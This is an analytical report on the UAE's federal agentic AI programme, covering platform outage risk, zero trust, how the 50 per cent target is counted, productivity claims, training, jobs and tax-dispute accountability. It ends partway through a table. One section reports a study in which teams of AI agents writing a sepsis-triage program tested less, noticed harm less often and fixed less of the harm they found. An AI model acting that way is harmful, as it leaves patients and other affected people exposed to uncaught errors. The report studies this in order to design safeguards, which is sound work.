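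Common rules and a single log may be worth more than the money. If agents from three bodies handle a resident's application and the result is wrong, investigators can follow the case from start to finish in a single log, but with three logs in different formats they may be unable to tell which agent acted first. The single log would also be one of the most sensitive databases in the country, because it would show whom every federal body had asked about and what it had asked.

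The drawback of a shared platform is that one failure could stop every agent at once. If the gateway, the data centre and the model each work 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently, an agent that needs all three will be unavailable for about 26 hours a year. Separate platforms might be down just as long, but at different times, so the rest of the government would keep working. The public would also notice an outage if FedAI supports Mira, as it is expected to, according to CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026).

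If the technical support agent runs on the same platform as the other agents, an outage would also disable the tool meant to repair it. In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres for about six hours. The failure also disabled many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to fix it, and some engineers had to travel to the data centres. Federal technicians will therefore need a way into the systems that doesn't depend on FedAI, and regular practice in using it.

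Dependence on suppliers is a slower problem. Al Bayan describes FedAI as open to new models, so in principle a ministry could replace one model with another. But developers write an agent's instructions to suit a particular model, and a replacement may handle them differently, so each agent would need retesting. That is a small job for one agent but a large project for hundreds, and a supplier can raise its prices by up to the cost of that project before switching becomes worthwhile. The number of agents could grow quickly. The Department of Government Enablement (2026) has a target of more than 1,000 in the emirate of Abu Dhabi alone.

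### The zero-trust policy

The Cabinet approved a National Zero Trust Security Policy on the same day as FedAI, along with a cybersecurity index and a framework for managing cyber crises. The announcement gives only the policy's name and doesn't connect it with FedAI. Zero trust is, however, a well-known approach.

Older networks checked people and programs when they entered, then let them reach almost anything inside. Under zero trust, the system checks every request, including those from inside the network. It verifies the sender's identity, the state of the device and the sender's right to use that particular resource, then grants only the access the task needs, for as short a time as possible.

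For the permit website, this would mean giving the support agent its own account instead of a technician's. Once the technician approved the repair, the agent would have permission to change the logging settings on one server for the next 15 minutes. If an attacker took over the agent an hour later, that permission would have expired. The same limits would need to apply to the gateway, because a request that has passed through it isn't necessarily safe.

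Zero trust limits who can do what, but an agent with the correct identity and permission can still make a bad decision. If the technician had approved deleting the logs, every check would have passed and they would be gone.

### When agents hand work to each other

On a shared platform, agents from different government bodies could also pass work to each other. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Agentic AI Agenda With Federal Framework for Ministries* describes systems that will coordinate across public-sector functions. When a resident changes jobs, the residency permit agent may act as if the employment contract agent has checked everything, when that agent has checked only its own part.

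Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that AI agents do behave this way. In one test, either a single agent or a team of nine wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to US$1,000 or less.

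The researchers had designed the task so that no program could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost US$4,000, discharging one cost US$500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated 27 of those 28 and nobody else would have cost US$1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to either miss patients or overspend, and teams missed more patients than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases that teams caught was 59 percentage points lower. With two weaker models, the gap was only one and five points.

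Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. The teams tested the finished program less often, found harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they found. Once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference in scores shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. They call the cause diffusion of responsibility, which can also make a bystander in a crowd less likely to help.

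Stronger models don't reliably solve the problem, but they don't always make it worse. In a second task, involving a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference.

Neither reviewing each other's work nor sharing a group chat reliably helped the agents. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. All the models came from Anthropic, and the agents were writing software together, so the size of the effect may be quite different for agents that pass permit applications between ministries.

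The remedy is also awkward for a government because an agent that can correct any step of a job change would need rights in the systems of several federal bodies, and zero trust is meant to prevent such broad access. The government could instead let one agent read the whole case and stop the case if needed, but leave corrections to the body concerned. That would be safer if an attacker took over the agent, but it might work less well. In the sepsis test, the researchers also tried having the programmers report safety concerns to the manager, who decided what to do, but this did not close the gap.

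## What half of government work means and how it is counted

Ministers have promised to move half of federal government work to agentic AI within two years, but their descriptions of that half have varied. On 23 April 2026, after a Cabinet meeting, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announced a framework to transform "50% of UAE Government sectors and services". Further down, the Dubai Media Office's text of the announcement adds operations to the list. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, published that day, mentions only services.

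| Date in 2026 | Occasion | Half of what |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Prime minister's statement | Sectors and services |
| 23 April | Official summary of the project | Sectors, services and operations |
| 12 May | Progress review | Operations |
| 18 May | Cabinet framework | Services and operations |
| 10 August | Workshop on the strategy work | Operations, services and tasks |
| 14 October | Statement by Al Olama | Federal services |
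| 25 November | Approved strategy | Operations, services and procedures |

Some of these differences in wording are probably loose drafting. The May review published by the Dubai Media Office and the August workshop report, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, are news items, and a missing noun in either may mean nothing. The November wording matters more because it comes from the strategy that the Cabinet approved, and it replaces "sectors" with "procedures". A sector could be as large as health or education, and officials could call it transformed after deploying one agent in it, whereas a procedure could be as small as checking a passport photograph. A few high-profile agents might therefore be enough to reach half of all sectors, but not half of all procedures.

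A second change makes the target easier, because the government could now reach 50 per cent with much simpler agents. In April the project was to implement "autonomous Agentic AI models". The November strategy, as Gulf News reported it, aims for "models supported by Agentic AI". If an employee asks an agent to find a rule and then decides the case alone, agentic AI has arguably supported the work, but the work is not autonomous. The new phrase may be a translator's choice, or it may reflect the new federal requirement for human review.

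### When the two years end

Two years from the announcement is 23 April 2028. The UAE Government portal gives the deadline as "by 2028", which could mean before that year begins or before it ends. On 14 October, the newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported Al Olama's statement that agents would provide half of federal services within the next two years. Taken literally, that moves the deadline to October 2028. Gokulan again reported "within two years" on 27 November, which would move the deadline to late November 2028.

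These statements most likely repeat a slogan rather than extend the deadline. But if the two years restarted with each statement, the government could never miss the deadline, and seven extra months would lengthen the original period by 29 per cent. Counting from April, 31 per cent of the two years had passed by 5 December 2026.

### One target or two

At the May retreat, Al Gergawi split the target in two. Aletihad reported that one of the project's five tracks would move 50 per cent of "institutional operations" to agentic AI, with specialised teams for human resources, finance, procurement and internal audit, and another would move 50 per cent of government services.

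With separate targets for internal operations and services, success in one can't hide failure in the other. Under a combined target, a government that converted 80 per cent of its internal operations and 20 per cent of an equal number of services would reach 50 per cent, though the public would notice little change. The November strategy sets a single 50 per cent target for operations, services and procedures together, so it may allow this result. Officials haven't said whether the separate targets still apply.

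Tax auditing doesn't fit well into either track, because it is neither one of the four internal functions nor a service that a business requests. The same is true of inspections, investigations and much other work that only a government can do. Yet Al Gergawi also told the retreat that agentic AI would power half of "our government work", and that he was confident of exceeding this. Whether he proves right may depend on whether such work is counted.

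### When a service counts as converted

None of the announcements defines a converted service. The closest thing to a definition is Mohamed bin Taliah's description of a true agent in August. Bin Taliah, who leads the services track, said such an agent understands what the customer wants, uses information the government already has, plans the work and carries out the steps itself, coordinating between government bodies and handling exceptions until the customer has a clear result, according to Al Bayan. He said the real change is that the government takes over the burden of carrying out the service from the customer.

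By this standard, the customer happiness agent would not convert any service. It only helps employees find information, so the customer still has to find the right form, fill it in and track the application. The agent may be very useful, but it would still be counted separately from one that renews a passport.

Bin Taliah's description also doesn't say how much of a service an agent must handle before the service counts as converted. Suppose a permit service receives 1,000 requests a month, and its agent completes 600 and passes 400 to employees. The whole service is converted if officials count services, but only 60 per cent of it is if they count requests. The employees may have saved much less than 60 per cent of their time, because the agent will tend to finish the simple requests and pass on the difficult ones.

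A workable rule might count a service once an agent handles at least 70 per cent of requests from start to finish, without more corrections or complaints than before. The exact percentage matters less than fixing it in advance. A request should still qualify if the law requires an employee to approve it, or many important services could never count. Services in which the agent only assists should be counted separately, which would also show whether those agents later take over more of the work.

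The count could become almost meaningless if connecting a service to Mira counts as converting it. All federal services are due to connect by the end of 2027, so the government would reach 100 per cent of services almost four months before the April 2028 deadline, even though Mira might only open the correct form for some of them.

### The missing list

To calculate a percentage, officials also need a list of everything that could be converted. On 18 May the Cabinet approved a list of services for the project's first phase, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The list is divided into four categories, for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. The announcement doesn't name the services or give their number, so outsiders can't tell how much of the government the first phase covers.

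Even a published list of procedures would need a fixed date, because the number of procedures may fall. In April the Cabinet adopted a code meant to simplify services and cut bureaucracy. Suppose a ministry has converted 40 of its 100 procedures, then abolishes 20 of the others as unnecessary. The converted share rises from 40 to 50 per cent, although no agent has taken on new work. Abolishing those procedures was still a good idea, and probably helped the public more than automating them would have. The government could avoid the confusion by freezing the April 2026 list and reporting abolished procedures separately. It would also have to decide whether to count a "service bundle", which Sheikh Mohammed mentioned in May, as one service or as each of the services in it.

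The Cabinet left much of the measurement to the ministries and authorities themselves. In each one, a team led by the minister or head sets targets and indicators for its own transformation. This makes some sense, because a good measure for visas may be useless for customs. However, Sheikh Mohammed also announced that the government would judge ministers and directors general partly by how fast they adopt the technology, which gives them a reason to choose definitions that are easy to meet. The 50 federal bodies could also each end up with a different definition, which would make their results impossible to add together.

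The first building phase encouraged a similar bias. Federal bodies had to choose services or processes to redesign and launch in 90-day sprints, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government*. With so little time, a sensible manager picks a small one with few exceptions. This is a reasonable way to learn, but the early rate of conversion will probably overstate how fast federal bodies can convert the harder half.

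Officials may be working on a common method of counting. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* mentions "task classification frameworks" among the plans officials presented in August. Such a framework could sort tasks by whether a person, an agent or both should do them, and that would be a good basis for a count. But officials have not published the framework or any percentage of work converted so far. The available numbers are counts of tools and participants, such as the 140 assistants on GovAI and the 50 bodies in the 90-day sprints.

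### Why the unit matters

Suppose a government offers 100 services and handles a million transactions a year. Ten popular services, such as paying fines and renewing identity cards, account for 80 per cent of the transactions. The other 90 share the remaining 20 per cent equally. A popular transaction takes an employee three minutes on average, because the website already automates most of the steps, while a rare one takes an hour. The popular services use 40,000 hours of staff time a year and the rare ones 200,000.

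| What the government converts | Share of services | Share of transactions | Share of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 popular services | 10 per cent | 80 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 50 rare services | 50 per cent | 11 per cent | 46 per cent |
| The 10 popular services and 40 rare ones | 50 per cent | 89 per cent | 54 per cent |

These figures assume that the agents need no help from employees in the services they take over. If officials counted services, the first plan would miss the federal target, although most people would deal with an agent most of the time. The second plan would meet it, but a typical resident might never use one of the 50 converted services. The second plan would also save far more staff time, so it isn't necessarily a way to game the target. Much of the tedious work may be in rare services. They are also harder to automate, because developers have fewer past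 cases to test an agent on.

If "half of government work" has an ordinary meaning, it is probably closest to half of staff time. Staff time is the hardest of the three measures to collect, because somebody has to record how long employees spend on each service before and after the change. The number of services is the easiest to collect but the least informative.

Abu Dhabi publishes the number of transactions on its TAMM app, which handled 55.5 million between January and mid-August 2026 and had 4.6 million users (Bayoumi, 2026, *55.5 مليون معاملة رقمية و4.6 ملايين مستخدم لـ «تم» منذ بداية العام*). That is about 12 per user, which suggests that people really use the app. But a parking payment and a factory licence each count as one transaction, and the total doesn't separate transactions completed by AI from those residents completed themselves on an ordinary form. The federal government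 would need that breakdown to measure progress towards its target.

### How much faster

The strategy also sets goals for speed and accuracy, which look much more modest than those Al Gergawi presented six months earlier. In May the strategy and governance track aimed to make complex decisions ten times faster and improve their accuracy and quality by 100 per cent. The Cabinet's November goals were to cut the time that operations and strategy development take by half or more, and to achieve a 90 per cent gain in the accuracy and quality of what the government produces.

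The May goal of making decisions ten times faster meant cutting the time they take by 90 per cent. The November goal of a 50 per cent cut would only double the speed. A decision that now takes 20 days would take two days under the May goal and ten under the November goal.

The two goals cover different work, so the government has not necessarily lowered its ambition. The May goal applied to complex decisions, while the later one applies to operations in general and to writing strategies. Officials may also have kept the May goal within its track and left it out of the announcement. But the goals overlap somewhat, since most strategies involve complex decisions, and the later goal is more realistic.

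Moving half of government work to agents is still demanding when combined with the target of cutting time by 50 per cent. If government operations take 100 hours and agents reduce half of those hours to zero, the other half still takes 50 hours, so the total falls by exactly 50 per cent. If agents make their half ten times faster, the total falls to 55 hours, and the government narrowly misses the target. To reach it across all operations, employees would also have to speed up the work that agents don't take over. If the target applies only to converted operations, it is much easier to meet, but total time then falls by only a quarter.

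By the same arithmetic, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, converting half the work can at most double output if the other half stays as slow as before, however good the agents are. This rules out the tenfold increase Al Gergawi described in May, when he spoke of giving 80,000 employees the productive capacity of 800,000.

The government also has to say whether it means the time employees spend working or the total time a task takes. A permit may take ten days even though an employee works on it for only 20 minutes, because it sits in a queue the rest of the time. An agent that starts at once could cut the wait by far more than half but save the employee very little time. Some waits serve a purpose. Suppliers get 15 business days to answer a public tender, and a ministry that halved that period would break the law and probably get worse bids.

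### What a 90 per cent gain in accuracy could mean

Accuracy can improve by 100 per cent only if it starts at 50 per cent or less. An office that already gets 80 per cent of its decisions right would have to reach 160 per cent. A 90 per cent gain, read the same way, requires a starting level below about 53 per cent. Federal offices are surely more accurate than that already, at least on routine work.

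The goal makes more sense as a 90 per cent cut in errors. If 10 per cent of outputs contain a mistake now, that would leave 1 per cent, a large and useful improvement. On this reading, the May goal was to have no errors at all, so lowering it to 90 per cent was a sensible correction. Officials may instead want 90 per cent of outputs to be accurate, but for many services that would be worse than today.

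Even the error-based reading needs a baseline, and officials haven't published one. The government could count how often it has to correct licences after issuing them. Errors are hard to define for a strategy or a complex decision. A plan to attract more investment may look wrong after a year and right after five, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. "Quality" is even vaguer. If officials have reviewers score it, the reviewers shouldn't know whether an agent helped to write the text.

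The April announcement describes a phased introduction across ministries, so officials could measure the gains fairly by comparing services that have an agent with similar ones still waiting, as the study of customer support employees did. For the first services to get agents, it may already be too late to record times and errors from before the agents arrived.

### Savings in Dubai and Abu Dhabi

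The emirates' separate programmes have produced large figures, and the federal project will probably produce the same kind. Dubai's 93 agents work in human resources, finance and procurement. In November, Saseendran reported that they were expected to carry out more than 34 million tasks a year, save over 812,000 working hours and cut costs by more than AED 151 million across 85 government entities.

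Dividing the AED 151 million by the hours saved gives about AED 186 (US$51) an hour. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about AED 335,000 per employee, a plausible full cost for a government employee. The AED 151 million is therefore probably the value of the saved time, not a separate saving. If so, Dubai will spend less only if it cuts staff or hires fewer people. Otherwise the benefit is staff time for other work, equivalent to about 450 full-time employees, or roughly five per entity.

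Dividing the hours by the tasks gives about 86 seconds saved per task, so most of the tasks must be small, such as filling in a field or matching an invoice to an order. If an employee had to spend 20 seconds checking each one, and the projection left this out, the checks would take about 189,000 hours and remove 23 per cent of the saving.

All of these are projections from the day Dubai presented the system, not measured results. The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) reported that a programme would assess hundreds more possible uses of agents across 33 government entities, but these are at an even earlier stage than the system.

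Abu Dhabi's best-known figure is a cost, the AED 13 billion (US$3.5 billion) that Rashid reported it is investing to transform its digital services by 2027. At Dubai's AED 186 an hour, Abu Dhabi would have to save about 70 million hours of staff time to recover that sum. Staff time alone can't sensibly justify the investment, and Abu Dhabi hasn't argued that it does. When it presented the plan in January 2025, it projected that the plan would add more than AED 24 billion to the emirate's economy by 2027. That projection measures economic output rather than government savings, and output is very hard to trace to one programme.

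Abu Dhabi's AutoGov is closer to a converted service than anything in the federal descriptions from May. Added to the TAMM platform in October 2025, it renews licences, pays bills and books routine health appointments for residents who have agreed to it. Ruba Al Hassan, an official at the emirate's Department of Government Enablement, said that to renew her car registration she enters her preferences, gives her consent and forgets about it. The number of renewals AutoGov completes without help, minus those residents have to reverse, would measure progress better than the AED 13 billion. The emirate's plans for predictive AI in healthcare will take longer to judge. Finding diabetes or heart failure early could prevent expensive treatment, but Rashid notes that only time will show how much money or how many hospital visits it saves.

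## How the programme is run and what it asks of staff

The president ordered the project, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed supervises it, and Mohammad Al Gergawi chairs the group that does the work. Officials called this group a taskforce in April, an executive committee in May and the National Committee for the Agentic AI Project by 19 June, when Aletihad's *New government work model strategic directive to realise leadership's vision* (2026) identified Haitham Al Rais as its secretary-general.

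Sheikh Mansour's supervision probably matters because of rank. Al Gergawi is a minister, but deputy prime ministers head several of the ministries he has to push, including finance, interior, defence and foreign affairs. On his own, he would find it awkward to tell any of them that their ministry was late. Sheikh Mansour is a vice president and chairs the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, which discussed the project in May, July and September.

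### The five tracks

At the May retreat, Al Gergawi divided the work into five tracks, which Aletihad listed with their leaders.

| Track | Leader | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and training | Ohood Al Roumi, minister of state for government development and the future | Train 80,000 federal employees |
| AI technologies and data | Omar Al Olama, minister of state for artificial intelligence | Approve systems, write adoption procedures and build infrastructure |
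| Operations and institutional support | Maryam Al Hammadi, secretary-general of the Cabinet | Move half of internal operations to agentic AI |
| Strategy and governance | Huda Al Hashimi, deputy minister of cabinet affairs | Speed up and improve complex decisions |
| Government services | Mohamed bin Taliah, assistant minister of cabinet affairs | Move half of government services to agentic AI |

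A single agent may depend on several tracks. The tax auditing agent needs auditors who can use it (Al Roumi), an approved system to run on (Al Olama) and a place in either operations or services, although it fits neither well. The FTA still has to make these parts work together.

None of the five tracks is mainly responsible for testing whether agents work. The track leaders have to spread the technology, so they have little reason to look hard for agents that the government should withdraw. A small testing team that reported directly to Sheikh Mansour would have more freedom to look for them.

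The two bodies closest to the project have set themselves higher targets than the rest. Al Gergawi's ministry plans to convert 75 per cent of its operations, services and specialised functions. Sheikh Mansour ordered the Presidential Court, which he heads, to convert the same share of its services within two years of June 2026. If these two go first, they can find problems that other bodies can then avoid. But both do a lot of drafting and coordination, so their experience may not help much with tax audits or passport renewals.

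### The May meetings

The prime minister first reviewed progress on 12 May, 19 days into the project, with Al Gergawi and Al Olama present. Al Gergawi reported that his team had started work and was identifying the requirements and mechanisms it would need, according to Middle East AI News' *PM reviews UAE government's Agentic AI project progress* (2026). Neither that account nor Sharjah 24's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews deploying agentic AI* (2026) mentions the four agents, which the government launched eight days later. Perhaps individual ministries had already built the agents and the project then adopted them.

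The next day, Sheikh Mansour's council looked at how ready federal bodies were for agentic AI and at proposals for training their staff, according to Sharjah 24's *Mansour bin Zayed chairs AI Council meeting in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

On 18 May the Cabinet required each ministry and authority to form a team led by its minister or head, with the managers responsible for services, operations, digital transformation and AI as members. The team both carries out the conversion and measures it, so the people doing the work know the services and have the power to change them.

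The Cabinet approved the first package of services at the same meeting. The prime minister mentioned a bundle for investors, but the formal list in Dubai Media Office's account has a category for the general public instead. The approval came three weeks before federal bodies met to map their services and choose which to convert. The Cabinet may have approved a provisional list for them to refine, or they may have chosen further services of their own.

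### The 90-day sprints

More than 300 officials from 50 federal bodies started the sprints at a workshop in Dubai, according to Aletihad's *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities* (10 June 2026). Each body had to choose a service or internal operation, redesign it around agentic AI and launch it within 90 days. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs would follow progress and help teams that needed it.

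The sprint had three phases:

- In the exploration phase, the body chose a service or operation.
- In the design phase, it worked out how the new version would run from the user's first step to the last.
- In the implementation planning phase, it defined the technical requirements and wrote the first plans for carrying them out.

None of these phases includes building or testing an agent, so a body could complete all three and have only a plan, even though the framework required a launch by the end. Ninety days may be enough to build a simple agent, but not if the body spends most of that time choosing and designing it.

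Officials discussed sensible criteria for the choice: how often people use a service, how many benefit, how clearly the body has documented the procedure, whether the data is up to date, and the likely effect on quality, cost and customer satisfaction. The reported criteria leave out the harm a mistake could do. Sending reminders about expiring permits and cancelling permits could score about the same, because both could be frequent, well documented and fully digital. An unnecessary reminder is a nuisance, but someone whose permit is wrongly cancelled could lose the right to live in the country.

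The 90 days, counted from 10 June, ended on 8 September. A day later, Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) described the project's first phase as building skills, surveying the government's work and setting priorities. Ministries had submitted projects, services and operations, which the government would launch "in the coming phase". Middle East AI News reported that the council also cleared the whole project for implementation.

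The sprints seem to have produced mainly proposals. Some bodies may have met the deadline without publicity, but if most of the 50 had launched an agent, the council would probably have announced it in its report. By December, visitors to Mira Lab could try services from 27 federal bodies. Some of these may have started as sprint projects, though demonstrating a service at a technology fair requires less than launching it.

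A delay of a few months would not be a serious failure, and launching 50 untested agents to meet a deadline would have been worse. But it does affect the timetable, because by 9 September the government had used 19 per cent of its two years and still had most of the conversion to do.

### Agents for strategy and policy

Aletihad's *UAE federal government officials attend agentic AI conversion workshop* (2026) describes an August meeting of more than 100 officials on strategy and projects, foresight, policies, government structures, performance, global competitiveness, and innovation. Officials called the meeting the operational start of the fourth track, although in June they had already shown agents for Cabinet business, strategic planning and legislation.

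Middle East AI News notes that many governments leave this kind of work out of their AI programmes. The agents' main attraction is speed. In May, Mark Daley of Western University told The National that a string of agents could prepare a minister's policy brief in perhaps 20 minutes instead of a day. He thought governments would probably need to work faster anyway, because they will have to make policy about AI itself.

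Mistakes in a policy brief are harder to catch than mistakes in a permit, because a person who gets the wrong permit will complain, but a minister who reads a clear, well-written brief can't see the study that the agents failed to find or the objection they left out. As a check, an official who knows the subject could write down the main options and risks before seeing the agents' version. That would use up some of the time saved, so it makes most sense for large decisions.

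### Training 80,000 people

The training programme is meant to reach the entire federal workforce, from ministers to new recruits. The Cabinet approved it on 18 May with five categories: leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce and people who will train others. The last category, which The National (2026) described as "additional support", may be the most important for reaching so many people, since 800 trainers could cover everyone if each taught 100 colleagues.

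The Cabinet also approved a digital learning platform, run with agentic AI, that would give each employee lessons suited to their job and current skills. This is a better idea than one course for all, because a procurement officer and a school nurse need to know different things about agents.

In May the government planned to develop the programme with universities and technology companies. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence helped with workshops in June. On 27 November officials named nine company partners: Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, AI71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and the consultancy Accenture. All but AI71 and Accenture are also partners in FedAI. These companies know their products well but also want to sell them. An Oracle trainer can teach a ministry to build an agent with Oracle's tools, but is less likely to explain when a cheaper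 tool, or no agent at all, would be enough. The university could teach staff how to choose between products.

Progress is hard to judge. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) and *الإمارات تطلق شراكات استراتيجية لتدريب 80 ألف موظف في «الذكاء الاصطناعي»* (Al Bayan, 2026) both covered the November launch, but neither gives the number of employees trained so far, and both describe the learning platform as still to be developed. The June and August workshops had about 1,000 participants in total, or just over 1 per cent of the workforce, though some people may have attended more than one. Other courses have probably run without much publicity, since the council described building skills as part of the first phase.

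If the programme were starting from zero on 27 November, it would have to train about 1,100 people a week to finish by 23 April 2028. Its stated aim is to turn employees into experts. An online course could easily reach that many people, but a few hours of video won't make anyone an expert in checking an AI agent's work.

A longer course of 40 hours for everyone would take 3.2 million working hours, which is what about 1,800 employees work in a year. Even a modest benefit would justify it, because saving each person about 11 minutes a day would make up those hours within a year.

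ADNOC has about one active model for every six or seven employees it trained. If the federal government reached the same ratio, it would have 12,000 agents. Someone would have to update each one when the rules changed and take it over when the employee who built it left.

### The link to promotion

Al Gergawi told the retreat that training would be "directly linked to promotions, appointments, and performance evaluation", but didn't explain how. Al Roumi leads the training track and chairs the Federal Authority for Government Human Resources, so she is well placed to write the rules. Sheikh Mansour's council discussed amendments on government human resources in July, according to Aletihad's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026), but that report doesn't connect them with the training.

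The effect will depend on what the government measures and rewards. If employees need only a certificate, most will learn just enough to get one. If managers count how often employees use agents, employees will use them for tasks that would be quicker to do by hand. The Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs have each created an award for their three best agents, which rewards people who build agents but not those who discover that an agent is unreliable.

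A practical test would be better. An examiner could give a tax auditor ten reports written by an agent, three with planted errors, and see which ones the auditor sends back. An auditor who approves all ten or rejects all ten hasn't learned to supervise an agent.

Timing could also make the link between training and promotion unfair. If the finance ministry's staff take the course in January and another ministry's staff have to wait until autumn, the later group could miss a round of promotions. The government could avoid this by leaving training out of promotion decisions until everyone has had a chance to take the course.

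### Could 80,000 people do the work of 800,000?

Al Gergawi set the training track the goal of giving 80,000 employees the productive capacity of 800,000, a gain of 900 per cent. He also told the retreat that global studies confirm AI can raise productivity by more than 40 per cent in some sectors. A 40 per cent gain would give 80,000 employees the output of 112,000.

Al Gergawi didn't name the studies or explain how he arrived at 800,000. The 40 per cent may come from Accenture, which projected in 2016 that AI could raise labour productivity by up to 40 per cent by 2035. That was a forecast for whole economies, so it can't confirm his figure. Another possible source is a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, in which 453 professionals did short writing tasks and those who used ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time. Cutting the time by 40 per cent allows 67 per cent more output,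 so this result would support a larger figure than his, but only for writing.

Evidence from government offices is less impressive. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 per cent of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. An evaluation at Britain's trade department found no robust evidence that the time saved there made staff more productive.

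| Source of the estimate | Gain in output | Equivalent workforce |
|---|---|---|
| British civil servants with Copilot | 6 per cent | 85,000 |
| Customer support employees (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond) | 15 per cent | 92,000 |
| Al Gergawi's figure for some sectors | 40 per cent | 112,000 |
| Short writing tasks (Noy and Zhang) | 67 per cent | 133,000 |
| The training track's goal | 900 per cent | 800,000 |

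The measured results all come from assistants built on older models, and in each case a person still did most of the work. Agents that complete whole tasks could do far better. Completing Daley's policy brief in 20 minutes instead of an eight-hour day would be a 24-fold gain, so a tenfold gain is quite believable for some tasks.

It is much less believable for the whole government, because by Amdahl's law handing half the work to agents can at most double output. Even at 75 per cent, the target of the two central bodies, output could at most quadruple, to the equivalent of 320,000 employees. Reaching 800,000 would require agents to take over at least 90 per cent of the work.

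Checking the agents' work lowers the limit further. Suppose an agent does a task that used to take an employee an hour, and the employee then needs 15 minutes to check the result. Even if the agent finishes instantly, the employee can do at most four times as much work as before. For a tenfold gain, each check would have to take no more than six minutes, and the employee would have to do nothing else all day. The government could save time by checking only a sample of routine cases, if the law allows it, but then more mistakes would get through.

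The 800,000 figure is best read as a slogan. A 40 per cent gain across the federal government would already be a huge success, and it would be a much more useful target because officials could tell whether they had reached it.

### What happens to the jobs

Faster agents also won't create ten times as much demand for most government services, such as passport renewals. If the amount of work stayed the same, a 40 per cent productivity gain would let about 57,000 employees do what 80,000 do now, and a tenfold gain would let 8,000 do it. Some work is growing, as more businesses register with the FTA, and improving services would take up some of the time saved. But a large gain would still leave many employees with less to do.

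Officials insist that people won't lose their jobs because of this. Al Gergawi said in May that AI "does not replace people but liberates them", giving them more time for family, creativity and starting businesses. In June Al Roumi described employees and agents working "as one team". However, the April announcement published by Dubai Media Office also lists lower operating costs among the project's aims. These aims conflict because they depend on the same hours. An hour that an employee spends with family doesn't produce more government work, and it lowers costs only if the government stops paying the employee for it.

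The concerns The National reported in May came mainly from the private sector. Companies that had cited AI as a reason for job cuts included Amazon, which was cutting 14,000 corporate jobs, and the bank Standard Chartered, which was cutting 7,000. Daley expected that within a year or two an AI agent would be able to do any task a person does with a keyboard and mouse. Such tasks make up most office work in a ministry. Nikhil D'Souza, who manages a human resources company in Dubai, expected employers to redesign jobs more than eliminate them, with employees supervising and checking AI systems instead of doing routine administration.

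Both could be right, because an agent may be able to do every task in a job while the employer still wants a person to be responsible for the result. But one person can supervise several agents, so redesigning jobs may also reduce their number.

The project's announcements from April to November include no target for cutting jobs or slowing recruitment. In late November the government still planned to train more than 80,000 people, which suggests it didn't expect a much smaller workforce soon. This is weak evidence, though, because officials have repeated the round number of 80,000 since May.

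The workforce could also shrink without any dismissals. If 5 per cent of federal employees left each year and the government replaced none of them, the workforce would fall from 80,000 to 72,200 in two years. Al Gergawi could still truthfully say that no agent had replaced a serving employee, but young people who would otherwise have been hired would lose out.

Foreign employees may have more reason to worry than Emiratis. The Cabinet's programme covers everyone, but Ata describes the November partnerships as developing expertise among Emirati employees, and officials repeatedly spoke of national talent. Foreign employees who lose their jobs may also lose the right to live in the country, since residence permits usually depend on employment.

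Hiring fewer beginners would eventually weaken supervision of the agents too. A new tax auditor learns what a suspicious ledger looks like by reading hundreds of ordinary ones. If agents read the ordinary ledgers, the FTA will need another way to train the people who are supposed to catch the agents' mistakes.

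## Who answers for an agent's mistake

The FTA answers for a tax assessment even if an AI agent did most of the work behind it. A federal decree-law on AI, announced on 8 December 2026, leaves responsibility with the body that has the legal power to act. But in practice the taxpayer has to find the mistake and object in time. If the FTA rejects the objection, the taxpayer also has to pay the disputed tax before anyone outside the FTA will review the case.

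### From a misread invoice to a tax bill

Suppose a trading company issues an invoice for AED 4 million before VAT with the wrong address on it, then cancels it with a credit note and issues a corrected one. During an audit, the tax auditing agent reads both invoices but misses the credit note. It reports AED 4 million in undeclared sales and AED 200,000 in unpaid VAT. The auditor opens both invoices, sees that they are genuine and accepts the finding. If the FTA issues the assessment a year after the tax was due, the penalty is AED 54,000, or 27 per cent of that VAT (a fixed 15 per cent plus 1 per cent a month).

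The company can contest this in up to four stages. The deadlines below come from the UAE Ministry of Finance's translation of the Tax Procedures Law and from Chambers' *Tax Controversy 2026* (2026), a guide by the UAE firm Willow Tax & Legal.

| Stage | Time to apply | Time for a decision | Payment required first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by the FTA (optional) | 40 business days | 40 business days, extendable by 20 | None |
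| Reconsideration by the FTA | 40 business days | 40 business days, extendable by 20 | None |
| Tax Disputes Resolution Committee | 40 business days | 20 business days, extendable by 60 | All the disputed tax |
| Federal court | 40 business days | Typically four months, or seven with a court expert | All the tax and at least half the penalties |

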